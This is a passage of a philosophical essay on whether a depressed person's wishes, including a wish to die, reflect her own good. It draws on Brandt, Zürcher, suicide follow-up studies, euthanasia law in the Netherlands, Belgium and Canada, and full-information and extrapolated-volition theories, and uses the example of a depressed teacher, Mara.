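The American psychiatrist Thomas Szasz opposed Kant's conclusion but also thought accuracy was irrelevant. In *The Case Against Suicide Prevention* (1986), he argued that suicide is the act of a responsible person and not a symptom, so the state should not prevent it by force. He had long held that "mental illness" is a metaphor. Szasz defended suicide as a political right without claiming that people who exercise it choose well. He thought others may offer help and try to persuade, but adults are free to make bad decisions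 about their own lives.

Szasz's argument requires depression to leave people able to decide, and some severely depressed patients lack that capacity. His argument is also about coercion, so a helper can't use it to work out what a person would want on reflection. He could have agreed that a person who wishes to die would reject that wish when well, and still held that nobody may detain her now.

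### Brandt's comparison of possible futures

The American philosopher Richard Brandt cared whether the judgement of a person considering suicide is accurate. In *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975), he describes the choice as one between "world-courses", or possible future histories of the world. In one, the person dies very soon, and in the others they die later, after different events. Brandt compares whole histories rather than just the person's own life because people care about what happens to others, including how their own death would affect those people.

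For Brandt, the rational choice is the world-course the person would choose if they made the best use of the available information and took all their desires into account, including those they don't have yet. Any reason for giving today's preferences extra weight today will be just as good a reason for giving tomorrow's extra weight tomorrow, so he concludes that the preferences of every period should count equally.

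If preferences count in proportion to how long a person holds them, a six-month episode gets one eightieth of the weight for someone with forty years ahead of her. If episodes return and take up a quarter of those years, the other years still get three quarters. Brandt's rule doesn't settle how to count the strength of a preference, and intense suffering may deserve more weight than its duration gives it. Even so, a few months would need an extreme weighting to decide the matter alone.

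Brandt acknowledges that death differs from other choices because a person who dies has no later preferences. But a person considering suicide is deciding whether the life ahead of her is worth having, and how she would feel about that life while living it is surely part of the answer. This is a reply to a critic who could say that preferences which never exist have no claim on anybody.

He then applies this to despair. Someone who has just lost a job or a partner may feel that nothing else is worth having, though we know that time usually changes this. Brandt also identifies errors in the person's preferences as they stand today, and says that the person must allow for them:

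- Depression narrows the range of possibilities a person considers. She should compare death with the best available alternative, but that is exactly what she is likely to overlook.
- It makes good outcomes seem less probable than they are. Part of the reason is that she forgets evidence for a more hopeful forecast, and she may resist the hopeful conclusion even when someone reminds her of it.
- Distant events feel small, as distant objects look small. This happens to everyone, but it means that future pleasures count for too little beside present pain.

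Knowing that one's judgement is faulty isn't enough to know what one would conclude if it were sound, so Brandt thinks it may be best to make no decision in such a state. He thinks anyone who must decide should recall how they reacted to similar prospects in a normal frame of mind. He adds that a moment of despair should be a time to reassess one's goals, while remembering how hard it is to do so objectively when depressed.

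Later research on depressed people's forecasts and memories supports much of this. But Brandt's remedy of recalling one's normal reactions may not help a severely depressed person, who, as Ratcliffe describes, may remember her whole past as unhappy. She may need to rely on a friend who was there, or on something she wrote at the time.

Brandt thought suicide could be rational in a painful terminal illness. He denied that uncertainty about the future rules it out in every case, since people have to act on probabilities. But he required it to be clear beyond reasonable doubt that the person would go on preferring death for the rest of her life. Someone in a depressive episode from which people usually recover can't meet that condition. Brandt also held that other people have an obligation to help anyone contemplating suicide, as they would anyone else in serious distress.

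### Losing faith in happiness

The philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks Kant was wrong to assume that suicidal people are usually calculating how much pleasure and pain they can expect. In *Suicide Intervention and Non-Ideal Kantian Theory* (2002), he argues that they have usually stopped believing that happiness is possible for them, and in extreme cases have lost their sense of who they are.

If Cholbi is right, telling someone that she will be happier next year may do little, because she no longer believes in happiness. Stronger measures, such as restraint, conflict with Kant's respect for autonomy. Cholbi's solution is to treat an emergency as a departure from ideal conditions that makes otherwise wrong manipulation, coercion and paternalism permissible.

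In *A Kantian Defense of Prudential Suicide* (2010), Cholbi argues that Kant's prohibition on suicide does not apply to some people who can no longer form a rational conception of their own happiness. A severe depressive episode can put someone in a very similar state for a few months. Much then depends on whether the state will pass, which the person in it is badly placed to judge.

In *Suicide and the Right to Die* (1973), the psychiatrist George Murphy argued against a right to suicide mainly on the ground that the wish to die is usually transient, so people want the right only temporarily. His objection applies even if the wish is reasonable at the time, because it depends only on most people who have the wish later losing it, which researchers can check.

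Mark Komrad, a later psychiatric critic, objects to doctors taking part, and Ratcliffe quotes his complaint that psychiatric euthanasia means killing the patients whose hopelessness psychiatrists exist to treat. Ratcliffe argues that other people can widen or narrow what seems possible to a depressed person. If so, a doctor who agrees that her case is hopeless may make it harder for her to imagine anything else, which is a reason for caution even when the doctor's judgement is sincere.

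### From depressive realism to hopelessness

Someone might use depressive realism to argue that a depressed person's wish to die is rational:

1. Depressed people judge more accurately than other people do.
2. So a depressed person who thinks her situation is hopeless is probably right.
3. A person whose situation is hopeless has good reason to want to die.
4. So her wish to die is probably rational.

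Claim 1 is doubtful, since the two large meta-analyses of accuracy found tiny effects in opposite directions. But claim 2 wouldn't follow even if claim 1 were true. A person can be slightly more accurate than others about a green light without being right that her life will never improve. The argument also requires that depressed people accurately forecast their own lives over many years, which the accuracy research doesn't show. The closest evidence covers forecasts for the coming month, in which people with high symptom levels were too pessimistic about pleasant events.

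A calculation shows how accurate hopelessness would have to be. Suppose that a clinic follows 100 severely depressed people, and that 10 of them will still be ill many years later. If someone says that she will never recover, her statement is evidence only to the extent that people who stay ill say it more often than people who recover:

odds after the statement = odds before × (share of the lastingly ill who say it ÷ share of the others who say it)

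Suppose that 10 of 100 depressed people stay ill, and that 8 of those 10 say they will never recover, as do 45 of the 90 who recover. Then 8 of the 53 people who say this are right, or about 15%, compared with the 10% of the whole group who stay ill. Because nine times as many people recover as stay ill, such statements would be right more often than wrong only if people who stay ill were more than nine times as likely to make them. That is very unlikely, because hopelessness is a symptom of depression and many people who recover have felt it.

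These numbers are invented. A clinic that sees only people whose treatments have failed repeatedly would have more patients who stay ill. If 40 in 100 stayed ill, and people made the statement at the same rates, it would be right about 52% of the time. But almost all of the increase would come from the patients' treatment history, which a doctor can read in their notes, and not from any insight that depression gives them.

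Claim 3 is a value judgement, and the experiments on accuracy provide no evidence for or against it. Someone can correctly expect to have depression for a long time and still find her life worth living, as many people do.

### Whether the wish lasts

In *Where Are They Now?* (1978), Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been stopped from attempting suicide between 1937 and 1971 to see whether they later died by suicide. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The other 6%, roughly 30 people, had died by suicide or in some other unnatural way. At a typical general-population rate of about 12 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect only one or two suicides in a group this size over 25 years. Their risk therefore remained much higher than average, but the great majority did not go on to die by suicide.

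Seiden's group includes only people who were reached in time. Those who hesitated longer were easier to reach and may have been less certain than people who died, so the result can't show that 94% of people who died by suicide would have lived on if someone had stopped them. The study also counted deaths, so we can't tell from it how many survivors were glad to be alive.

Reviews of hospital patients are consistent with Seiden's main finding. *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, by Robert Carroll, Chris Metcalfe and David Gunnell (2014), pooled studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves and estimated that 1.6% died by suicide within a year and 3.9% within five years. About 16% harmed themselves again within a year and survived. An earlier review by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House (2002) estimated that more than 5%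 had died by suicide after nine years.

The hospital figures include some people who harmed themselves without intending to die. This lowers the death rate, so the figures probably overstate how often a firm wish to die goes away. Many patients also received treatment afterwards, and we can't tell from the figures what would have happened without it. The figures do support Murphy's claim about people in a crisis, since most of those who survive one don't later die by suicide.

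People who ask doctors to end their lives because of long psychiatric illness are a different group. Lieve Thienpont and colleagues (2015) described 100 Belgian patients who had made such requests between 2007 and 2011, in *Euthanasia Requests, Procedures and Outcomes for 100 Belgian Patients Suffering From Psychiatric Disorders*. Fifty-eight had depression, and most had more than one disorder. The doctors approved 48 requests, and 38 people withdrew theirs before a decision. By December 2012 the outcomes were as follows:

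| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Alive, with the request on hold | 48 |
| Alive, with the request still in progress | 9 |
| Died by euthanasia | 35 |
| Died by suicide | 6 |
| Died in other ways | 2 |

After doctors approved their requests, eight of the patients postponed or cancelled because knowing that they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. Supporters of the practice can say that approval helped these patients, while critics can reply that the patients wanted relief, which someone might have given them in another way. The study had no comparison group, so its results can't settle the dispute.

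Thienpont, the lead author and a psychiatrist, had assessed all 100 patients after they asked for euthanasia and were referred to her or found her themselves. The sample therefore leaves out patients who never asked and those whose doctors had already talked them out of it. The follow-up was also short for the most recent patients.

The approvals create a more serious problem, because nobody can learn whether the 35 people who died by euthanasia would have changed their minds. If the doctors correctly identified people whose wishes would never change, none of them would have. If the doctors chose no better than chance, the 35 would have resembled the other 65, of whom 48 put their requests on hold, and about 26 of the 35 would have done the same. The study is compatible with any number from zero to about 26.

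### Dutch and Belgian law

Dutch law permits euthanasia if the doctor meets six criteria of due care. The patient's request must be voluntary and well considered, and the suffering must be unbearable with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must inform the patient about their situation and outlook, and doctor and patient must both be convinced that there is no reasonable alternative. The doctor must also consult at least one independent doctor and carry out the procedure with due medical care. Regional committees review every reported case afterwards and expect "great caution" when the suffering comes from a psychiatric disorder.

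In Belgium, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia lists similar requirements. The request must be voluntary, considered and repeated, and the patient must have a serious and incurable condition that causes constant and unbearable suffering that nobody can relieve. If the patient is not expected to die in the foreseeable future, the doctor must consult a second colleague, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the condition, and wait at least a month after the written request. Wels and Hamarat (2025) put the cutoff for foreseeable death at twelve months and note that psychiatric patients are commonly expected to live longer than that.

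| 2025 | Netherlands | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases of euthanasia | 10,341 | 4,486 |
| Cases for psychiatric conditions | 174 | 74 |
| Psychiatric share | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The Dutch figures come from *Jaarverslag 2025*, the annual report of the euthanasia review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie). The Belgian count of 74 comes from the country's euthanasia commission (Federale Controle- en Evaluatiecommissie Euthanasie). These totals cover all psychiatric conditions, not just depression.

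The number of Dutch euthanasia cases on psychiatric grounds fell by about a fifth in 2025, from 219 in 2024, but there were only 56 in 2015, according to the figures Ratcliffe cites. The review committees decline to speculate about why the number fell. Nineteen of the people who died in 2025 were between 18 and 30, and none were minors. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) said the rise among young people was a reason to ask whether psychiatry had gone further than it could justify.

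The Dutch report doesn't count refused requests, which the committees think may outnumber granted ones, so its figures can't show how strict doctors are. In one psychiatric case, the committees found that a doctor had failed to meet the criteria by not consulting an independent psychiatrist.

### Whether depression can be called incurable

Both laws require a judgement about the patient's future, and doctors disagree about whether anyone can make it for depression. In CityNews' *'A stab in the back'* (2026), Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of a Canadian psychiatric hospital, says that diagnoses can change and that people whom doctors thought resistant to treatment can improve. He wants agreed, evidence-based criteria for incurability, and for distinguishing a request for assisted dying from suicidal intent, before any law allows it. Tim Holland, a doctor who provides assisted dying,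 replies that "incurable" is hard to define for physical illnesses too. He accepts that the judgement can be harder for depression than for widespread lung cancer, but thinks doctors can make it for both.

Udo Schuklenk and Suzanne van de Vathorst argued in *Treatment-Resistant Major Depressive Disorder and Assisted Dying* (2015) that excluding competent patients with treatment-resistant depression from assisted dying is unfair discrimination. Part of the dispute is about what "incurable" means. It could mean that the person will never recover, or that she has tried every treatment she can reasonably be expected to try. A doctor can apply the second meaning without predicting whether she will recover. But her illness may affect which treatments she considers reasonable, since someone who can't imagine getting better has little reason to put up with side effects.

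Scott Kim, Raymond de Vries and John Peteet (2016) studied 66 Dutch psychiatric cases in *Euthanasia and Assisted Suicide of Patients With Psychiatric Disorders in the Netherlands*. Ratcliffe reports that depression was the main source of distress in 55% of them, and that every patient had tried treatment without success. But 56% had also refused at least one treatment, and the consulted doctors disagreed with one another in 24% of cases. The refusals may have been sensible after years of failed treatment, but they make it hard to say that nothing would have worked.

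Doctors also can't learn from their mistakes in these cases, because once a patient judged incurable has received euthanasia, nobody can find out whether she would have recovered. The best available check would be to follow patients whom doctors judged incurable but who didn't receive euthanasia. Even that would be imperfect, because doctors may refuse euthanasia to the patients they are least sure about.

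### Canada's postponed extension

Canada legalised medical assistance in dying, or MAID, in 2016, and in 2021 extended it to people whose natural death is not reasonably foreseeable. Parliament excluded people whose only condition is a mental illness, but set the exclusion to expire in March 2023. Parliament later postponed the expiry to March 2024, and then to March 2027, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026).

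In June 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended keeping the exclusion indefinitely. In *Dissenting Report*, three senators, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026), called the committee's process flawed and criticised the quality of the evidence it had heard. Instead, they wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

The government followed the committee's advice. In October it introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the expiry date. The bill would also prevent someone with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet any part of the definition of an incurable condition. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, cited doctors' disagreement about incurability and feared that people might turn to MAID because they couldn't get mental health care. The second concern would apply even if doctors could identify incurable depression perfectly.

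By late November 2026 Parliament had not made a final decision. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), the House of Commons had voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to a committee. The exclusion would expire under existing law unless both the House and the Senate approved the bill before 17 March 2027. Fakti's *Canada indefinitely postpones assisted dying* reports a pending court challenge to the exclusion, so the courts could still overturn whatever Parliament decides.

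### Whether a wish can come from an illness and still be one's own

Unlike Canada's Parliament, Swiss and German courts have asked whether the wish to die comes from the illness. In 2006 Switzerland's highest court distinguished a wish that expresses a treatable mental disorder, and so calls for treatment, from a competent person's considered and lasting decision. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court required the decision to arise independently of mental illness.

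Zürcher (2022), in *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, rejects this test. He assumes from the start that assisted suicide is sometimes justified, and asks only whether a mental illness rules it out. He sets out the argument he opposes roughly as follows:

1. A wish to die deserves respect only if it expresses what the person fundamentally cares about.
2. Mental illness caused this person's wish to die.
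3. A wish that mental illness caused can't express what the person fundamentally cares about.
4. So this wish doesn't deserve respect.

Zürcher accepts claim 1 and grants claim 2 for the sake of argument, but denies claim 3. He argues that all our wishes have causes and that most people never chose what they love. If having a cause made a wish unfree, no wish would be free. Following Harry Frankfurt's account of which desires are a person's own, he asks whether the person, on reflection, stands by the wish as part of what matters to her, however it arose.

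A less extreme case shows that he has a point. Someone who has recovered from depression might decide never to take a particular drug again because of what it did to her. Her illness is one cause of this decision, but she can now think clearly about the drug, and nobody would dismiss her decision as a symptom.

Another objection to the argument is that everyone's true self wants to live. Frankfurt himself remarked that miserable people who die by suicide would generally prefer "to give up not their lives but their misery". Zürcher replies with Aristotle's example of a captain who would rather keep his cargo but chooses to throw it overboard in a storm to save the ship. Similarly, someone may regret the circumstances behind a wish and still hold the wish as her own.

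But the captain knows there is a storm and can judge how bad it is, whereas a depressed person may be judging her circumstances with the faculty that the illness has affected. Zürcher partly allows for this. He accepts that a delusion or a surge of deep sadness can make people disregard their own fundamental wishes, and he says clinicians should help patients find reasons they have lost sight of, without forcing those reasons on them.

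Ratcliffe's paper came out two years before Zürcher's, so it isn't a reply, but his account makes Zürcher's test harder to apply. A patient who can't imagine anything improving may calmly endorse her wish to die, and so may someone with the "tyrannical coherence" that Gough describes. Both would seem to meet Zürcher's condition because they are ill.

The cause of a wish is also evidence about it, though not decisive evidence. Depression produces thoughts of death in people who care about very different things, and in most of them the thoughts fade as the episode ends. A wish to die that appears with the episode is therefore weak evidence of what a person fundamentally cares about. This doesn't restore claim 3, since there may be exceptions, but it justifies starting from doubt when a depressed person's wish to die is new.

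Zürcher responds to the worry that a wish to die may pass by arguing that healthy people's wishes change too, including the wish to live, and nobody thinks this makes them less authentic. That is true, but authenticity isn't the only consideration, because a person who dies can no longer change her mind. He accepts that this justifies extra caution if the caution prevents more harm than it causes by prolonging people's suffering. For someone in a first episode that is likely to end within a year, the balance clearly favours waiting and treatment. His objection is strongest for people who have been ill for decades, who are also the patients doctors disagree about most.

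Mara has not said she wants to die. If she did, her friend wouldn't need to decide whether Brandt or Zürcher is right before acting. The friend should take her seriously, ask her directly about it, stay with her and get professional help the same day.

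## Which version of the person an extrapolation should consult

In an emergency, Mara's friend can act without a theory of what is good for her. When a decision is less urgent, such as whether to press her to accept a colleague's help, the friend has time to ask which of Mara's wishes should count: the ones she has now, the ones she would have with the facts corrected, or the ones she would have when well. Philosophers who tried to define a person's good by her own wishes faced much the same choice.

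### What a fully informed person would want

On a full-information account, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed and rational. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives examples that make this view attractive. A thirsty person no longer wants a drink once he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged no longer wants this on learning that the man is the defence lawyer, not the accused. In both cases, the later preference seems better because of the new information.

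Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The person repeatedly calls to mind, as vividly as she can, the available facts that bear on a desire, at times when those facts could influence it. The desire is rational if it would survive this and irrational if it would fade. Brandt called the procedure "cognitive psychotherapy", though he meant a thought experiment, not a treatment. The test counts only changes caused by the facts, not those caused by an impressive therapist or a relaxed mood that someone has induced.

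To test Mara's wish to cancel her doctor's appointment, we would imagine her picturing the months she may spend ill if she cancels, the friends who worry about her, and a doctor whose job is to see patients. If she did this every day for some weeks, she might lose the wish.

Asking what the informed self wants for itself leads to odd results. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013; CEV means "coherent extrapolated volition") gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. A fully informed version of this person already knows the time, so doesn't want to look it up. Peter Railton avoided the problem in 1986 by treating the informed self as an adviser, so that a person's good is what the adviser would want the ordinary self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach who craves milk. Lonnie is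 dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse, so an informed Lonnie would want the ordinary Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Railton's change matters when we consult the well self. The well Mara enjoys staff parties, but if she were advising the depressed Mara this month, she would know that Mara would feel nothing at a party, and she might suggest tea with one friend instead.

### Why the facts may not be enough

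Unlike Loeb's thirsty person, who was missing one fact, a depressed person may not be missing any. Rudnick's patient, who refused treatment because she no longer cared how things turned out, already accepted that it might help. She could learn everything else about her illness and still refuse. She could also reason without error and pursue her own goals effectively, as Railton also requires, because her refusal followed from her indifference and recovery was no longer one of her goals.

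Someone might reply that she isn't fully informed, because full information includes vivid knowledge of what it is like to be well. Ratcliffe thinks people with some severe forms of depression can't imagine this. The reply then depends on what "vivid" means. If being informed requires her to feel the attraction of a better future, then informing her partly cures her before her wants are considered. If it only requires her to know the facts about that future, she can know them all and remain unmoved.

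Muehlhauser and Williamson quote several definitions of this kind. Set beside Brandt's, they show how rarely a theorist mentions the person's state of mind:

| | What the idealised person has |
|---|---|
| Sidgwick (1874) | Accurate foresight of the consequences of every action open to her |
| Rawls (1971) | Careful reflection on the relevant facts, including what carrying out each plan would be like |
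| Brandt (1979) | Repeated, vivid exposure to the available facts |
| Harsanyi (1982) | All the relevant facts, the greatest care in reasoning, and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice |
| Railton (1986) | Full and vivid information, no errors of thinking, and no failures to pursue her goals effectively |

Only John Harsanyi's definition includes a state of mind. Brandt's earlier book, *Ethical Theory* (1959), discounted attitudes that come from an abnormal state of mind, but his 1979 test relies on facts alone.

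A theorist therefore has to either add health as a separate condition or accept what a fully informed but still depressed person would want. Accepting it means that if Mara would refuse all help even when fully informed, being left alone is good for her. Most people would find that hard to believe of someone likely to recover within the year.

The requirement that the person be well needs a separate defence, though, and general accuracy is not a good enough reason to exclude the depressed outlook from "the state of mind most conducive to rational choice." The two large meta-analyses of accuracy found only tiny differences between depressed people and others, and they disagreed on the direction.

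Depression can also leave a person with too few desires for a desire-based theory to use. Mariqueo-Russell, in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, considers the objection that, if only desires matter, severe depression does people no harm, because someone who wants nothing has no frustrated desires. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, replies that this problem arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all, and that recognizing this weakens the objection. Mara isn't in that state. She wants to feel better but also wants to ask nothing of anybody, so her problem is that her desires conflict.

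### Objections to the informed adviser

David Velleman objected to Brandt's test in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), arguing that facts have no single vivid form. People can represent the same fact in words, pictures or a story, and each version may affect their desires differently. Suppose Mara learns that a drug helps half the people who take it. She could picture a patient laughing with her children, or a patient who feels sick for a month and gets no better. Both pictures fit the fact, but a depressed person will probably find the second more gripping. A helper who chooses the first for her influences the result.

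Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". Muehlhauser and Williamson set out four of his objections. The first is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes, so she has a different informed self for each period of her life, and these selves may give conflicting advice. Picking one looks arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trading one off against another. The helper has this difficulty with Mara, whose informed selves in May and November may disagree.

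Two more objections concern how an adviser could come to know all the lives open to a person. Sobel thinks the adviser could judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can spoil her judgement of another. So the most plausible arrangement is for her to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike having lived it, and the procedure might drive her mad.

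People who have recovered from depression are real but limited examples of this adviser, because they have lived in both states. They have the weakness Sobel describes, since they recall the episode from a very different outlook. Depressed people who were once well have the same weakness when they recall being well.

According to *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, Loeb largely agrees with Sobel and adds that learning enough would take lifetimes. Limiting the adviser to the science of the person's own day would avoid this problem, but Loeb thinks it makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lived. For example, whether an effective treatment was good for a depressed woman could depend on whether a trial of it had been published yet.

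Rosati (1995) asks why anyone should listen to a fully informed adviser. She argued, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review, that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and that full information might change someone so much that the connection breaks. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly holds that the standards for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own goals. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), makes the related point that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, an adviser who never tires may not understand why an evening at home means so much to a tired teacher.

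This objection applies less strongly to a well Mara than to an all-knowing one, because the well Mara is much closer to the present Mara and shares most of her memories and commitments. But if Mara cares about almost nothing now, even last year's Mara may seem a stranger to her. It then matters whether a person's good has to connect with what she cares about now or only with what she is capable of caring about. Sarch (2010) describes the second, weaker requirement and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for this kind of view succeeds. Since Mara cared about her friends until the winter, she is presumably still capable of it, so seeing them could be good for her under the weaker requirement.

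David Enoch raised a more basic problem in 2005, in a passage that *Against utilitarianism* quotes. People have a reason to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a flat battery. Similarly, if a person's wishes make things good for her, we seem to have no reason to prefer the wishes of an informed or healthy version of her.

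A helper who prefers the wishes Mara would have if she were well is treating them as evidence, perhaps about how her life will go for her over the coming years. Muehlhauser and Williamson interpret personal extrapolation this way, as a method by which an AI could learn roughly what is valuable to someone, not as a definition of value. Gwern similarly points out that most of Sobel's objections assume the adviser must never make a mistake. A helper can drop that assumption, because their advice only has to be better than it would be if they relied on Mara's words alone.

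### An adviser who looks down on ordinary life

Sobel's remaining objection is that an idealised self, used to a near-perfect existence, might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to how we might view the prospect of life after an accident that badly damaged our minds. The idealised self would be judging the ordinary life by how far it falls short of her own and not by what it is like. They think the objection applies to extrapolated volition too, and that an extrapolation which endorsed killing the person would count against the method.

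One good reply in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* is that an adviser who finds a person's life poor compared with her own should want to raise it to her level. This is realistic for depression, since most depressed people have already been in the better state and will probably return to it.

The other reply comes from a commenter who refers to himself as Eliezer and is almost certainly Yudkowsky. He traces the adviser's mistake to the known tendency to feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. Suppose an ordinary good life rates 7 out of 10. An adviser at 9 would see that life as a loss of 2 points, which at double strength feels like a loss of 4, while someone in a depressive episode at 3 would experience it as a gain of 4. Yudkowsky would have the adviser rate each outcome without reference to her own position, and would give her an accurate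 model of how the actual person would feel.

Any adviser for Mara needs the same correction. Mara may now be comparing this month with last year, and if she were well she might be so frightened of depression that she would see no value in a month spent ill. If a model of anyone's reflective wishes gave the answer Sobel feared, a helper should conclude that the model had failed.

Muehlhauser and Williamson propose a "parliament", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to deal with the other three objections. A computer would simulate versions of the person extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths, and some of these versions would vote on decisions and trade votes. No one would have to live several lives or forget any of them, and voting would provide a way to combine conflicting views.

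The outcome then depends heavily on who gets a seat. Suppose that a parliament has one delegate for each of a person's 20 adult years, and that each delegate keeps the outlook of that year. A woman who was depressed for one of those years would have 19 well delegates and one depressed one, while a woman who has been depressed since she was twelve would have 20 depressed delegates. Muehlhauser and Williamson similarly warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could fill the parliament with insane ones. If delegates can trade votes, a depressed delegate who cares only about refusing help could give up her vote on every other subject in return for support on that one.

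### Applying Yudkowsky's theory to Mara's ideal

Yudkowsky imagined reducing Fred's hatred and concluded that Fred would then reject his wish to kill Steve. A helper could likewise imagine Mara's depression lifting and consider whether she would still wish to ask nothing of anybody. But Yudkowsky was entitled to reduce the hatred because Fred hoped to stop hating people. The comparison holds only if Mara wants to be rid of her depression, as many depressed people do.

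Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred stopped believing the myth that had inspired it. Mara's ideal may be less stable, since it might fade by the summer along with her other symptoms. Yudkowsky still puts his conclusion about Fred at a medium distance, meaning that Fred would need long persuasion to accept it. He adds that if people routinely altered their own minds, regret after such a change would seem as ordinary as regret after opening the wrong box. Treatment for depression is one of the nearest things people have to altering their own minds, and a patient who has recovered before may find it easy to imagine looking back on this winter with regret.

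Other parts of the theory could make Mara's situation worse:

- *Thinking faster.* Yudkowsky says this clause covers giving a person's existing ways of thinking more computing power. Ines, the teacher who gave her successes half weight, would simply arrive at the wrong answer sooner.
- *Being more the person one wished to be.* Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates this clause as perfect self-knowledge together with better self-control or a better ability to change oneself. With more self-control, Mara might get better at refusing help. With the ability to change herself, she might remove the depression first.
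- *Choosing what to count.* Before asking what Fred's volition wants, Yudkowsky would ask which of his desires Fred wants it to include. Mara might answer that her wish to feel better is selfish and shouldn't count. The filter would then remove the wish that could have led her to accept help.

One option is not to start an extrapolation from a severely depressed mind at all. Yudkowsky discusses something similar for infants and, more briefly, for people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. He speculates that humanity might define a range of satisfactory starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it first. A six-year-old, for instance, would have to reach something like eighteen before deciding what to become. He says the moral answer isn't obvious.

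Extending the idea to depression has some appeal, because Mara had a satisfactory mind by anyone's standard until recently. But other people would decide whose minds count as satisfactory, and a broad exclusion would take decisions away from many people. Most depressed inpatients have decision-making capacity, and people with mild depression clearly have satisfactory minds.

A designer might try a narrower correction and leave out the emotions that seem to do harm. Yudkowsky considers extrapolating people's compassion without their hatred, and points out that this relies on the designer's own judgement that compassion is the good one. He would prefer to extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements. Removing Mara's sadness and guilt would remove her grief if her mother died in the autumn, and her reason to apologise if she broke a promise to a pupil. Asking Mara which of her feelings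 she would like to have less influence avoids this, though she may answer that she deserves to feel guilty.

He warns against defining a quality as whatever someone with more of it would say it is, and the warning applies to health too. A helper makes this mistake by defining the well Mara as whatever the well Mara would recognise as well. Defining health as the absence of depressive symptoms is better, but those symptoms include feelings of worthlessness and guilt. If the helper requires them to be gone, then "the well Mara doesn't think she is worthless" is true by definition and gives no evidence against the depressed Mara's opinion that she is worthless.

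A helper can avoid most of this circularity by using the other symptoms to define recovery. Suppose that Mara is sleeping and eating normally, can concentrate, has her energy back and enjoys things again. That leaves open what she would think of herself and whether she would still want to ask nothing of anybody, and the answers could surprise the helper.

### Whether the ideal should count

There is a good case for treating Mara's wish as a self-ideal like Fred's. A wish doesn't become worthless because someone holds it while ill. Rosati objected that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. On his view, an extrapolation that drops Mara's ideal leaves out part of her. A helper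 who drops it for being gloomy but keeps her wish to be generous is also choosing among her ideals by the helper's own taste.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, make a similar point about all idealised preferences. People may or may not want to decide by calm reflection, with full information and plenty of time. Some feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so even what it means to act in someone's interest depends on what she thinks of her own preferences.

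On the opposing view, Mara's ideal of asking for nothing seems to depend on a belief that may be false, that she isn't worth the trouble her requests cause other people. Her colleague may like teaching the extra classes. The ideal also conflicts with her daily advice to her pupils to ask when they are stuck. And it keeps her away from the people most likely to help her recover, so the longer she follows it, the longer she may hold it.

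We can't tell from Mara's behaviour which of these views is right. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) that an observer can't work out from someone's actions both what she prefers and how rational she is without making assumptions about what is normal or reasonable. An AI system that watched Mara refuse ten offers of help could conclude that she values independence and acts on it sensibly, or just as easily that she would like help and judges badly when someone offers it. Watching more refusals wouldn't help, because she would refuse under either explanation.

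The more promising approach is to separate the ideal from the weight Mara gives it. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Mara wants very much to feel better, that wish should be weighed against her ideal of independence. Her past is a guide to how much weight she used to give the ideal. If she already admired independence when she broke her wrist but still accepted help with her classes, the extrapolation should give the ideal roughly the weight it had then. If she has always refused help, even in good years and when refusing made things harder for her, the helper has much less reason to reduce that weight.

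### Reasons to consult the well self

The most natural reason to consult the person as they would be when well is that they may later regret what they chose while depressed. Yudkowsky argued for giving Fred box B partly because Fred would look back and wish he had chosen it. If Mara resigns in February, she will probably wish in June that she hadn't. Most of the recovered patients in the Maudsley study approved of the decisions doctors had made for them, which suggests that such predictions are often right.

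Expecting regret helps a person choose only when she would regret one option and not the other. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries, and will prefer being married if she stays single. She will regret either choice, so expecting regret doesn't help her choose. Mara's case is usually clearer. If she keeps her job and recovers, she is unlikely to wish she had resigned while she was ill. But a lawyer who left work during an episode might be glad of it for the rest of her life, and would have been equally content had she stayed and recovered her old ambition.

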